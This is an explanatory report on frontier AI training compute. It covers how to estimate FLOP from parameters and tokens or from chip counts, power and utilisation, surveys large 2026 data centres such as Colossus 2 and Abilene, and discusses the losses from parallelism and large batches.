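# Training compute at the AI frontier: what large clusters deliver and how much reinforcement learning adds

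## What is training compute, and what are the stages of a training run?

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to produce an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. In the usual shorthand for such large totals, 3.8e25 FLOP means 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers, forecasters and lawmakers use training compute as a rough measure of a model's scale (the EU's AI Act has a threshold at 1e25 FLOP), partly because outsiders can often estimate it from a few published facts.

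FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, which is the speed multiplied by the time. The two are easy to confuse because "FLOPs" is used for both. *Transformer math*, a guide from the open research group EleutherAI, gives hardware throughput "in FLOPs", while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) uses the same word for a total. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which delivered about 4e14 FLOP/s, so the cluster ran at about 6.6e18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a total of 3.8e25 FLOP takes 67 days without interruptions. A cluster ten times as fast would finish in about a week, but the training compute would be the same.

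### Parameters, tokens and the factor of six

A language model is mostly a stack of large tables of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Llama 3's averages about 3.9 characters of English per token). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and multiplies that vector by one table after another to predict the next token.

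When a token passes through the model, each parameter in those tables takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. This is the forward pass, and it is all that a finished model needs to produce output. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the error in the prediction would change if the numbers in the model changed. For each table, the backward pass takes two more multiplications of the same size, each taking 2 FLOP per parameter per token. One gives the gradient for the parameters, which is the direction in which to nudge them. The other gives the gradient for the table's input, which is needed to continue the calculation to the layer before. The backward pass therefore takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and the two passes together take 6.

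The derivation is in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook. The estimate itself is older: Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, already used it. With N parameters and D tokens of training data, training compute C is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

In a dense model, N is the number of parameters, since every token passes through all of them. A mixture-of-experts model splits many of its tables into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. Only the parameters a token passes through, the active parameters, do any arithmetic for it, so N is the active count. *UberWeb* (2026), which estimates the training compute of a dozen open models, follows this convention. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which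 each token uses 49 billion. It has about four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but needs about an eighth as much training compute per token. Idle experts still take up chip memory, and routing creates traffic between chips, but the idle experts add nothing to the FLOP count.

Llama 3.1 405B makes a good first example because Meta published everything that the rule needs. The model is dense, with 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

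6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP.

Meta and the research group Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of such estimates, both give the same figure. Older papers use petaflop/s-days, which Kaplan and colleagues define as 8.64e19 FLOP each. The run comes to roughly 440,000 petaflop/s-days.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active ones, and its pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens:

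6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP.

That is less than a tenth of the Llama figure. Using 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6e25 FLOP, eighteen times too much, and wrongly suggest that DeepSeek had used more compute than Meta. The number of tokens matters as much as the number of parameters. Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and UberWeb estimates its training compute at 1.7e24 FLOP, about half of DeepSeek-V3's total.

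### What the rule leaves out

The derivation covers only multiplication by parameters. Attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it, also multiplies the tokens' vectors with one another, without using parameters. The compute this takes per token grows with the length of the context. Kaplan and colleagues deliberately left it out. Their models mostly processed 1,024 tokens at a time, and this extra compute stays small as long as the model's width (the length of the vectors) is well above a twelfth of the context length.

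Contexts have become much longer since then. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, a report on a 32-billion-parameter coding model, keeps the term and puts the cost per token at

6N + 6dLS,

where d is the width, L the number of layers and S the sequence length. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At sequences of 8,192 tokens, the length for most of its pretraining, attention adds about 4% to the 6N term. At 131,072 tokens it adds 67%. But Meta used the longer sequences for only about 800 billion tokens and raised the length in six steps, so even if all of those tokens had run at the maximum length, the extra cost would have been about 3.4% of the whole. The figure of 3.8e25 is therefore a little low, by well under a tenth.

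The rule is less accurate for CWM itself. Its developers trained it on 5 trillion tokens, in sequences of up to 131,072 tokens. At that full length, ordinary attention would take 1.6 times as much compute as all the multiplication by parameters. The developers restricted three layers in four to a window of 8,192 tokens, which reduces attention at full length to about half the compute of the parameter term. DeepSeek-V4 restricts attention further. In some layers of its smaller model, a token attends only to 512 selected entries and a short window of recent text, however long the context is. The formula above would greatly overstate the compute that attention takes in a model like that.

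Sources also differ on the attention term. The online textbook and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for scaling analysis, count 12dLS, while Kaplan and colleagues and the CWM team count 6dLS, presumably because they leave out the half of the calculation that a model reading from left to right never uses. Conventions also differ on embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back, which make up about 1% of the parameters in Llama 3.1 405B but a much larger share in a small model. These differences don't change the total for a frontier model much, but they can matter in research on small models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the same training runs with three compute formulas and gets scaling exponents (how fast the error falls as compute grows) between 0.065 and 0.074.

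The rule also leaves out recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them would take about 84 terabytes of memory in the textbook's example of a model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and 4 million tokens per batch. Developers therefore often store only some of the results and recalculate the rest. Repeating the whole forward pass would add 2 FLOP per parameter per token, bringing the total to 8 instead of the rule's 6. This extra work normally does not count as training compute because it is not part of the model's own arithmetic, but it makes the run take longer on the same chips. Developers can avoid at least some of it. Meta tuned its memory use until it could train Llama 3 on 8,000-token sequences without this kind of recomputation.

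### The stages of a training run

Both worked examples give total compute for pretraining, which is only one part of the final training run. The final training run is the training that produces the released model, and it excludes experiments and failed attempts.

In pretraining, the model starts from scratch and learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Half of Llama 3's pretraining data was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, and the rest was code and non-English text. For a long time, this stage took nearly all the compute. DeepSeek reports that pretraining took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train V3, or 96%.

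In mid-training, the next stage, developers shift the data towards code, mathematics and instruction-style text, and they lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Many also extend the context beyond the 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of early pretraining, as the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. The term is new, and although *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal definition, *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that none is widely agreed. *OctoThinker* places the stage between pretraining and post-training in both tokens and compute, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) gives the same order for the amount of data. That amount varies widely between models. The model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens and mid-trained on about 100 billion,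 a little over 1% as many, while CWM was pretrained on 8 trillion and mid-trained on 5 trillion.

Some of the disagreement is over where pretraining ends. The CWM team treats mid-training as the second stage of pretraining, and the Llama Team does the same with its long-context stage. The boundary matters because the scale of reinforcement learning is usually expressed as its compute divided by pretraining compute. For CWM, counting mid-training as pretraining makes that ratio more than a third smaller.

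Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good responses, such as a question with its answer or a task with a worked solution. It takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, as in pretraining, but uses far fewer tokens (100 billion for CWM). Producing the examples may also take compute. Most of Llama 3's fine-tuning data came from models. For each prompt, the team typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers and kept the one that a reward model (a network trained to score answers) rated highest. An estimate based on the size of the fine-tuning set leaves out the compute used to generate the discarded answers.

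Reinforcement learning (RL) uses a score in place of the example answer. The model attempts a task, and a program or another model scores the attempt, which is called a rollout. An update then makes the choices behind high-scoring rollouts more likely. In CWM's software-engineering tasks, a rollout could run to 128 turns and 131,000 tokens, and it earned the full reward if the model's fix passed a set of hidden tests. The 6-FLOP rule doesn't cover all the compute RL uses, because the model has to generate each rollout before training on it. The Llama Team considered RL algorithms of this sort less stable and harder to scale, so it used a simpler method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. DeepSeek did use RL for V3, but all of V3's post-training, including fine-tuning, took 5,000 chip-hours, under 0.2% of the total. That figure excludes the training of DeepSeek's R1 models,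 from which V3 got part of its reasoning ability.

### Precision, utilisation and two meanings of "effective compute"

Converting chips into FLOP involves three hardware terms. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each value, 16 in the BF16 format and 8 in FP8, and fewer bits give a higher peak speed. Utilisation, often called MFU (model FLOPs utilisation), is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Meta reports 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B. The scale-up domain is the group of chips connected by the fastest links, which was a server of eight chips in Meta's cluster and is a rack of 72 in Nvidia's newer NVL72 system. The chip designer Reiner Pope works through the NVL72 example in a lecture for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

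None of the three can be worked out from a total in FLOP alone. Pretraining V3 took 3.3e24 FLOP, which, spread over DeepSeek's chip-hours, is about 3.4e14 FLOP/s per chip. That is somewhat less than Meta got from each H100, although DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in the faster FP8 format.

"Effective compute" has two largely unrelated meanings. People who run hardware may mean the FLOP that a cluster usefully delivers, after idle time and failures. The Llama Team's "effective training time" is a related measure, the share of elapsed time that went into useful training (above 90%). Meta's 16,384 chips could in theory have done a little over 9e25 FLOP in 67 days, and their effective compute in this sense was 3.8e25 FLOP.

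People who study AI progress usually use "effective compute" to mean physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. As a hypothetical example, if new methods reach the same performance with a third of the FLOP, a run of 3.8e25 FLOP with those methods counts as 1.1e26 FLOP of effective compute, measured against the older methods. Epoch AI has to allow for this effect when it infers a model's undisclosed compute from benchmark scores. It compares the model only with others at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, because a comparison with older, less efficient models would make the estimate too high.

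The hardware meaning of "effective compute" reduces a compute figure, while the algorithmic meaning usually increases it, so a mislabelled figure can be several times too high or too low. From here on, this report uses "effective compute" only in the algorithmic sense and calls the share of peak speed that hardware delivers "utilisation".

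## How much training compute can 100,000 or 300,000 GB200-class chips deliver?

The 6 × N × D rule needs the size of the model and the amount of data, and developers of the largest models rarely publish either. The hardware offers another route to the same total:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training.

GB200-class chips are the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, which belong to the Blackwell generation that followed the H100's. Each has a peak speed of about 2.5e15 FLOP/s in BF16, two and a half times the H100's 9.9e14. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 of these chips therefore deliver

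100,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.8e26 FLOP.

The table repeats the calculation for other clusters and compares each result with GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI has never published that figure, but outside estimates put it at about 2e25 FLOP.

| Cluster | Peak speed (BF16) | Training compute in 90 days at 35% | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 9.9e19 FLOP/s | 2.7e26 FLOP | 13 |
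| 100,000 GB200-class | 2.5e20 FLOP/s | 6.8e26 FLOP | 34 |
| 300,000 GB200-class | 7.5e20 FLOP/s | 2.0e27 FLOP | 100 |
| 400,000 GB200-class | 1.0e21 FLOP/s | 2.7e27 FLOP | 136 |

At these speeds, 100,000 GB200-class chips would repeat GPT-4's training in less than three days and Llama 3.1 405B's in five. With 300,000 chips, GPT-4's training would take about 21 hours.

The 35% is a little below the 38–41% that Meta reported for 16,384 H100s, which leaves some room for the extra losses in a much larger cluster. Ninety days is a convention and is somewhat longer than the 67 days in the Llama 3.1 example.

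### Changing one input at a time

The formula multiplies its inputs, so a percentage error in any one of them causes the same percentage error in the result. Each row below changes one assumption and holds the others fixed.

| Assumption | 100,000 GB200-class | 300,000 GB200-class |
|---|---|---|
| Base case (35%, 90 days, BF16) | 6.8e26 FLOP | 2.0e27 FLOP |
| Utilisation of 25% | 4.9e26 | 1.5e27 |
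| Utilisation of 45% | 8.7e26 | 2.6e27 |
| 60 days | 4.5e26 | 1.4e27 |
| 180 days | 1.4e27 | 4.1e27 |
| FP8 at the same utilisation | 1.4e27 | 4.1e27 |

The length of a training run affects total compute more than utilisation does, although utilisation gets much of the attention in discussions of large clusters. Varying utilisation across this whole range changes the total by less than a factor of two. A developer who trains for 180 days on 100,000 chips gets as much compute as one who trains for 60 days on 300,000.

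Numerical precision is the hardest input to determine from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its database of AI data centres, assumes 8-bit arithmetic because, to the group's knowledge, most frontier training runs use it. If so, the BF16 figures are on the low side for a model trained in 2026. But switching to FP8 doubles the peak speed but not necessarily the speed achieved in training. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8 and got 3.4e14 FLOP/s per chip, which is a third of an H100's BF16 peak but only a sixth of its FP8 peak, so the FP8 row is best read as an upper limit. The utilisation and the peak speed also need to refer to the same precision, because multiplying 35% from a BF16 run by the FP8 peak assumes that FP8 training reaches the same utilisation.

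Even a correct chip count determines training compute only to within about a factor of ten, because the total also depends on utilisation, training time and numerical precision. At 25% utilisation for 60 days in BF16, 100,000 GB200-class chips deliver 3.2e26 FLOP. At 45% utilisation for 180 days in FP8, they deliver 3.5e27 FLOP, which is eleven times as much and more than the base case for 400,000 chips.

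### What counts as one chip

Chip counts are often ambiguous, partly because of Nvidia's product names. A GB200 "superchip" combines two Blackwell GPUs with one conventional processor, and an NVL72 rack contains 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. Read literally, "100,000 GB200s" means 200,000 GPUs, which would deliver 1.4e27 FLOP in the base case, compared with 6.8e26 for 100,000 GPUs.

In Epoch AI's experience, an industry source that reports "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs rather than 50,000 pairs. Power is a good way to check. SpaceX took over xAI (now SpaceXAI) in February 2026 and described the Colossus 2 site in its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the filing lists the first cluster there as "approximately 110,000 GB200 processors" with about 210 megawatts (MW) of compute power, or 1.9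 kilowatts (kW) per processor. A Blackwell GPU alone draws about 1.2 kW at full load. Since 1.9 kW is not enough for two GPUs and their share of the server, each processor in the filing must be a single GPU.

Data sheets introduce another factor of two because Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which half of the values in each small group are zero and the chip skips multiplying them. Ordinary training doesn't meet that condition, so Epoch AI halves the published numbers. For example, the H100's data sheet lists 3.958e15 FP8 operations per second, or 1.979e15 after halving.

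Headline speeds also tend to use the lowest precision available. Halving the number of bits doubles a GB200's peak speed, so FP4 is four times as fast as BF16. Multiplying 100,000 superchips by the sparse FP4 speed of 4e16 FLOP/s gives 4e21 FLOP/s. Counting 100,000 GPUs at dense BF16 gives 2.5e20 FLOP/s, a sixteenth as much, yet either cluster could be described as having 100,000 GB200 chips.

Analysts and companies often compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. The result depends on the numerical precision. Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit speeds, at which a Blackwell GPU performs 5e15 operations per second and counts as 2.5 H100s. The ratio is the same in BF16. But the H100 has no FP4 mode, and comparing Blackwell's FP4 speed with the H100's FP8 speed gives a ratio of 5. A site with 400,000 Blackwell GPUs therefore has one million H100-equivalents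 at the first ratio and two million at the second.

Companies rarely say which conversion they use when they quote H100-equivalents. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an announcement from the maker of an AI coding tool, refers to "Colossus 2's million H100-equivalents". At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 400,000 GPUs, close to the 440,000 that Epoch AI counted at the site in June 2026, so Cursor was probably using dense speeds at 8 or 16 bits. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* mentions Musk's aim of 50 million H100-equivalents by 2030. That would take about 20 million GB200-class chips at the same ratio, but only 10 million on the FP4 count.

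Under the 8-bit definition, one million H100-equivalents deliver 2.7e27 FLOP of training compute in the base case, if the chips run half as fast in BF16 as in FP8, as the H100 and Blackwell GPUs do.

### From megawatts to chips

Owners often announce a site's power but give no details about its chips. For GB200-class hardware, one can estimate the number of chips by assuming about 2 kW per chip. This figure excludes cooling, though it is sometimes described as covering everything.

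The S-1's figures work out to 1.9 kW per chip for Colossus 2's first cluster and 2.0 kW for the second, which has 110,000 GB300 processors and 220 MW. Epoch AI interprets these figures as covering the servers, which contain conventional processors and memory as well as GPUs. It multiplies them by 1.14 to include the rest of the computing equipment, which gives IT power, the capacity needed for all the computing hardware on the site. This raises the first cluster's 210 MW to 239 MW, or 2.2 kW per chip.

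The figure is slightly lower at the Abilene campus in Texas, which Oracle equips for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), each of its eight buildings has 103 MW of IT power, and the first holds about 50,000 GPUs, or 2.0 kW per GPU.

To account for cooling and electrical losses, Epoch AI estimates a facility's peak capacity by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. For each Abilene building, it compared six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW and settled on 147 MW, or 2.9 kW per chip.

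| What the power figure covers | Per GB200-class chip | 100,000 chips | 300,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1.9–2.0 kW | 190–200 MW | 570–600 MW |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | 2.0–2.2 kW | 200–220 MW | 600–660 MW |
| Whole facility at peak, with cooling | 2.4–3.1 kW | 240–310 MW | 720–920 MW |

A "one-gigawatt data centre" could therefore hold 450,000 to 500,000 of these chips if the gigawatt is IT power, but only about 320,000 to 420,000 if it is the whole facility's capacity.

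Published power figures for Abilene differ. In 2025 outside analysts expected about 400,000 chips and 900 MW of total power. Epoch AI now gives 824 MW of IT power, while its review of OpenAI's US sites puts the planned capacity of the whole facility at 1.2 gigawatts (GW). The number of chips is the same in both accounts. The 900 MW may be closer to the site's average draw, since Epoch AI estimates that data centres of this kind use 60–80% of their capacity on average.

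The 2 kW rule applies only to GB200-class chips. An H100 takes about 1.4 kW of IT power but has only two fifths of the speed of a GB200-class chip, so a megawatt of H100s delivers much less compute. Amazon's Trainium2 chips also need more power for the same arithmetic. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking from early November, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, came first in power with 1,037 MW but third in computing speed, behind Colossus 2 and Abilene. New Carlisle has 1.27 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.81 kW at Abilene.

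When the owner discloses neither the chips nor the power of a data center, Epoch AI starts from satellite images. It counts the cooling units around a building, estimates how much heat they can remove, and divides by an overhead factor to get IT power. It then infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying about one quarter earlier, and divides the IT power by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

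### The clusters that exist

On Epoch AI's definition, 300,000 GB200-class chips are about 758,000 H100-equivalents. By late November 2026, Epoch AI listed five sites above that level: Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta were only just above it, at 770,000 and 769,000. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Shortly after that, Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, reached 100,000 H100-equivalents.

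The table covers the main Nvidia, Trainium and TPU sites (TPUs are Google's own AI chips). All H100-equivalent and power figures are outside estimates by Epoch AI, though some are based on chip counts or power figures from the owners. The last column shows the training compute each site would deliver in the base case if all of it went into a single run. This is an upper limit, because most of these sites have several users or also do other work.

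| Site | Main users | Chips, and who gives the count | IT power | H100-equivalents | 90 days at 35%, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 (owner) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 4.0e27 FLOP |
| Abilene | OpenAI | about 403,000 Blackwell GPUs (Epoch AI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 2.7e27 FLOP |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | nearly 500,000 Trainium2 in October 2025 (owner), more since | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 2.2e27 FLOP |
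| Pryor (North) | Google | no count found | no figure found | 637,000 | 1.7e27 FLOP |
| Lake Mariner | Anthropic | 125,600 TPU v7 (Epoch AI) | 210 MW | 293,000 | 7.9e26 FLOP |
| Colossus 1 | Anthropic | 150,000 H100, 50,000 H200 and 30,000 GB200 (owner) | 340 MW | 276,000 | 7.4e26 FLOP |

**Colossus 2.** This Memphis site has the most detailed public record, but the sources disagree on the number of GPUs. The S-1 describes the two clusters of 110,000 GPUs each and a further expansion of at least 220,000 GB300s. Epoch AI concluded from the cooling equipment and gas turbines visible in images that the first cluster was running by October 2025, the second by April 2026 and the expansion by June, for a total of 440,000 GPUs. In September Musk gave a higher figure on X, 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. A November Hardwareluxx article, *MLPerf Training v6.1*, repeats his figure.

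Musk said the multiples of 110,000 come from the number of fibre-optic cables that fit into a central switch, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Climbs Premarket As Musk Teases 3 Nvidia Chip Waves*. Each block at Colossus 2 is therefore close to the 100,000-chip case in the first table.

Musk also announced three more waves of 220,000 GB300s each, one within a week, one in November and a third in late December "if we get lucky". The first wave would have brought the site to 770,000 chips, which need at least 1.5 GW of IT power. In late November, Epoch AI listed the site at 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to about 584,000 chips. Either the new chips were late or Epoch AI had not yet counted them.

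The first explanation has a precedent. Early in 2026, Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* reported, citing Musk, that the site had started operating with 1 GW and about 550,000 chips. Epoch AI estimated the site's power that January at 239 MW, enough for the first 110,000 chips. Musk's posts are useful evidence of what SpaceXAI intends to install, but the chips he mentions may not be running yet. The S-1 deserves more weight because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors there.

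**Abilene.** The chip count comes from an outside source, but the owner has confirmed most of the power. On an earnings call on September 10, 2026, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk said the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, with 618 MW. Oracle gave no date for the last two, so Epoch AI projects November 1 based on how long an earlier building took. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, lists 302,400 B300 GPUs for the campus. The first two buildings have another 100,800 or so of the older B200s. If the last two buildings are running, the 400,000-chip cluster that analysts expected in 2025 now exists, at about 1.0e21 FLOP/s in BF16. If they aren't, the campus has about 302,000 GPUs, which matches the 300,000-chip case.

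**Amazon and Anthropic.** In October 2025, Amazon said its seven buildings at New Carlisle held nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, all for training and running Anthropic's Claude models, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025). Epoch AI estimated that the site then had 300,000 H100-equivalents, so one Trainium2 counts as about 0.6 of an H100. The site's chips provided less than a third of the compute of Abilene's 400,000. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) gives 818,000 H100-equivalents for October 2026, or roughly 1.3 million chips at the same ratio. A smaller Trainium2 site in Mississippi had 214,000 H100-equivalents in July, according to Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026), which lists Anthropic only as a possible user.

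Each of Lake Mariner's 125,600 TPU v7 chips counts as 2.3 H100s, nearly as much as a Blackwell GPU. Results from MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that times standard training jobs, support this comparison. Hardwareluxx reports that 8,192 Nvidia GB300s finished the benchmark's DeepSeek-V3 job in about 10% less time than the same number of TPU v7s. For a rough estimate, a TPU v7 can therefore count as one GB200-class chip, which puts Lake Mariner a little above the 100,000-chip case.

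Google spreads its TPUs over many sites. The largest that Epoch AI listed in November was Pryor (North), with 637,000 H100-equivalents, or about 250,000 GB200-class chips. Google's other sites are smaller but often close together. Epoch AI estimates that four sites in and around Omaha and Lincoln, Nebraska, had a total of about 510,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2026. If Google can train one model across several sites, a ranking of single sites understates how much compute it can use for that model. All these figures are outside estimates.

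**Colossus 1.** Musk's three numbers for this site add up to 230,000 GPUs. That roughly matches the figure from Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site and described it as having over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW (Epoch AI, *Colossus 1*, 2026). In autumn 2025, Epoch AI temporarily lowered its estimate of the site's compute from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents while SpaceXAI replaced the cooling system. The site has slightly more GPUs than two blocks of Colossus 2, but it is half as fast because most of them are H100s and H200s. Tom's Hardware reports that the mix of GPU generations made the site inefficient for training SpaceXAI's Grok models, and that Musk rented it out for inference (running finished models) instead.

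Companies mostly announce capacity for the coming years in gigawatts, without naming a single site. The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* lists up to 5 GW of additional Amazon capacity for Anthropic and about 3.5 GW of additional TPUs. At Lake Mariner's 1.7 kW per chip, 3.5 GW of IT power would run about two million TPU v7s. These are totals for a company's whole fleet, which also has to serve customers, so they are the wrong numbers to use for training cluster size in the formula.

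## What is lost, and what is gained, when a cluster is three times larger?

The hardware formula gives 300,000 chips exactly three times the training compute of 100,000. In practice they deliver less than that, because chips have to exchange data and sometimes wait for it, very large batches get less learning out of each token, and a larger cluster breaks down more often. It is hard to say how much is lost, because the best public measurements stop at roughly 10,000 to 16,000 chips.

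### How developers split a run across chips

The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training needs several times that for gradients and other working data. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so developers split the model as well as the training data across chips, usually with several methods at once.

Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, its own copy of the model and a different part of the batch, the set of tokens processed between two updates of the model's parameters. Before each update, the copies average their gradients so that they stay identical. In a common variant, each chip stores only a slice of every layer, collects the other slices just before it needs them and then discards them. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's site that draws on a lecture by Horace He, treats this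 variant as the default. A chip can fetch the next layer's parameters while it works on the current one, so the transfer adds no time as long as it finishes before the computation does.

Tensor parallelism splits each large multiplication among several chips. The chips have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start, so this communication is much harder to overlap with computation. Developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up domain, where the links are fastest.

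Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. In both the forward and backward passes, each mixture-of-experts layer sends every token's vector to the chips that hold its experts, then sends the results back. NVIDIA describes this exchange as a main limit on training speed for DeepSeek-V3, because delays at every layer of every step add up.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers. Traffic is light because each group only passes its output vectors to the next. But the last group is idle when a batch starts, and the first is idle while the last ones finish. Groups also wait for one another when their work is unequal. For a DeepSeek-V3 benchmark in June 2026, NVIDIA reduced this imbalance to under 1% and saved 4% of the total time. Better overlap between expert traffic and arithmetic gained another 8%.

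The methods have different limits, and the post on parallelism shows where sharded data parallelism, the variant with sliced layers, reaches its own. It compares two times for each step:

compute time = 6 × tokens per batch × active parameters / (number of chips × speed per chip)

communication time = 3 × size of all parameters / (chips per scale-up domain × network bandwidth per chip)

More chips shorten the arithmetic time but not the communication time. One example is DeepSeek-V3 on GB300 racks, with two bytes per parameter, 100 gigabytes per second of network bandwidth per chip, a batch of 60 million tokens and the base case's 35% utilisation. Communication takes 0.56 seconds per step. The arithmetic takes 1.5 seconds on 10,000 chips, 0.15 seconds on 100,000 and 0.05 seconds on 300,000. Beyond about 27,000 chips, the chips would mostly wait for the network.

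A dense model would reach that point only at about 490,000 chips, because it uses every parameter it sends over the network to process every token. DeepSeek-V3 has to send the parameters of all its experts, though it uses only some of them for each token.

Pipeline parallelism helps because each chip handles only the parameters of its own layers. For Llama 3, Meta split each layer over 8 chips and the stack of layers over 16 groups, and ran 128 copies of this arrangement, for a total of 16,384 chips. According to the equations, a larger batch or a larger scale-up domain would also help.

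### Why more chips need larger batches

Every group of chips needs at least one sequence of text to work on. In Meta's arrangement, each group of 8 chips handled one sequence at a time, so 16,384 chips processed 2,048 sequences at once. At 8,192 tokens each, that is a batch of about 16.8 million tokens. One sequence takes 6 × 405 billion × 8,192 ≈ 2.0e16 FLOP, which 8 chips running at 4e14 FLOP/s each can do in about 6.2 seconds. The groups work in parallel, so a step takes the same time. The 15.6 trillion training tokens make about 930,000 steps, or 67 days, which agrees with the estimate from total compute.

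If Meta had used more chips in the same arrangement, it would have needed more sequences per step. Only chips in the same scale-up domain can share a sequence efficiently, so the limit is 8 chips per sequence in Meta's servers and 72 in an NVL72 rack. The table shows how this affects the batch size if sequences stay at 8,192 tokens.

| Cluster | Chips per sequence | Sequences at once | Tokens per batch |
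|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s | 8 | 2,048 | 16.8 million |
| 100,000 GB200-class | 8 | 12,500 | 102 million |
| 100,000 GB200-class | 72 | 1,389 | 11 million |
| 300,000 GB200-class | 8 | 37,500 | 307 million |
| 300,000 GB200-class | 72 | 4,167 | 34 million |

With full racks, 100,000 chips can use a smaller batch than Meta used with a sixth as many chips, and 300,000 chips need only about twice Meta's batch. These are the smallest batches the arrangement allows, and longer sequences would make them larger. The model's tables must also be big enough to split 72 ways, which should not be a problem at this scale.

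Large batches are a problem because of how gradients work. A gradient from one batch is an estimate, and averaging over more tokens makes it less noisy. While there is a lot of noise, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps, so the run finishes sooner without needing more tokens. Once the estimate is accurate, another doubling saves few steps, and most of the extra tokens are wasted. The critical batch size marks the transition. Kaplan and colleagues described it with two equations, where B is the batch size and B_crit the critical batch size:

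tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B / B_crit)

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit / B)

A run at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of training steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) reported a critical size of 1 to 2 million tokens for its largest models at the end of training, and found that the size rose as the loss (the prediction error) fell. Consistent with this, Meta started training Llama 3 with batches of 4 million tokens and raised them to 16 million in stages.

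The critical batch size for today's largest models is not public. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of the limits to scaling assumed batches of 60 million tokens, a figure rumoured for GPT-4, and speculated that the usable size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. If the critical size is 60 million, a 100,000-chip cluster with racks of 72 chips, which has a batch of 11 million tokens, needs 19% more data than the minimum. A 300,000-chip cluster with the same racks has a batch of 34 million and needs 57% more than the minimum. Tripling the cluster therefore raises the number of tokens needed by about a third, unless the larger model tolerates larger batches or the developer splits each sequence over several racks. With servers of 8 chips, the 300,000-chip cluster would have a batch of 307 million tokens, need six times the minimum data and waste most of its compute.

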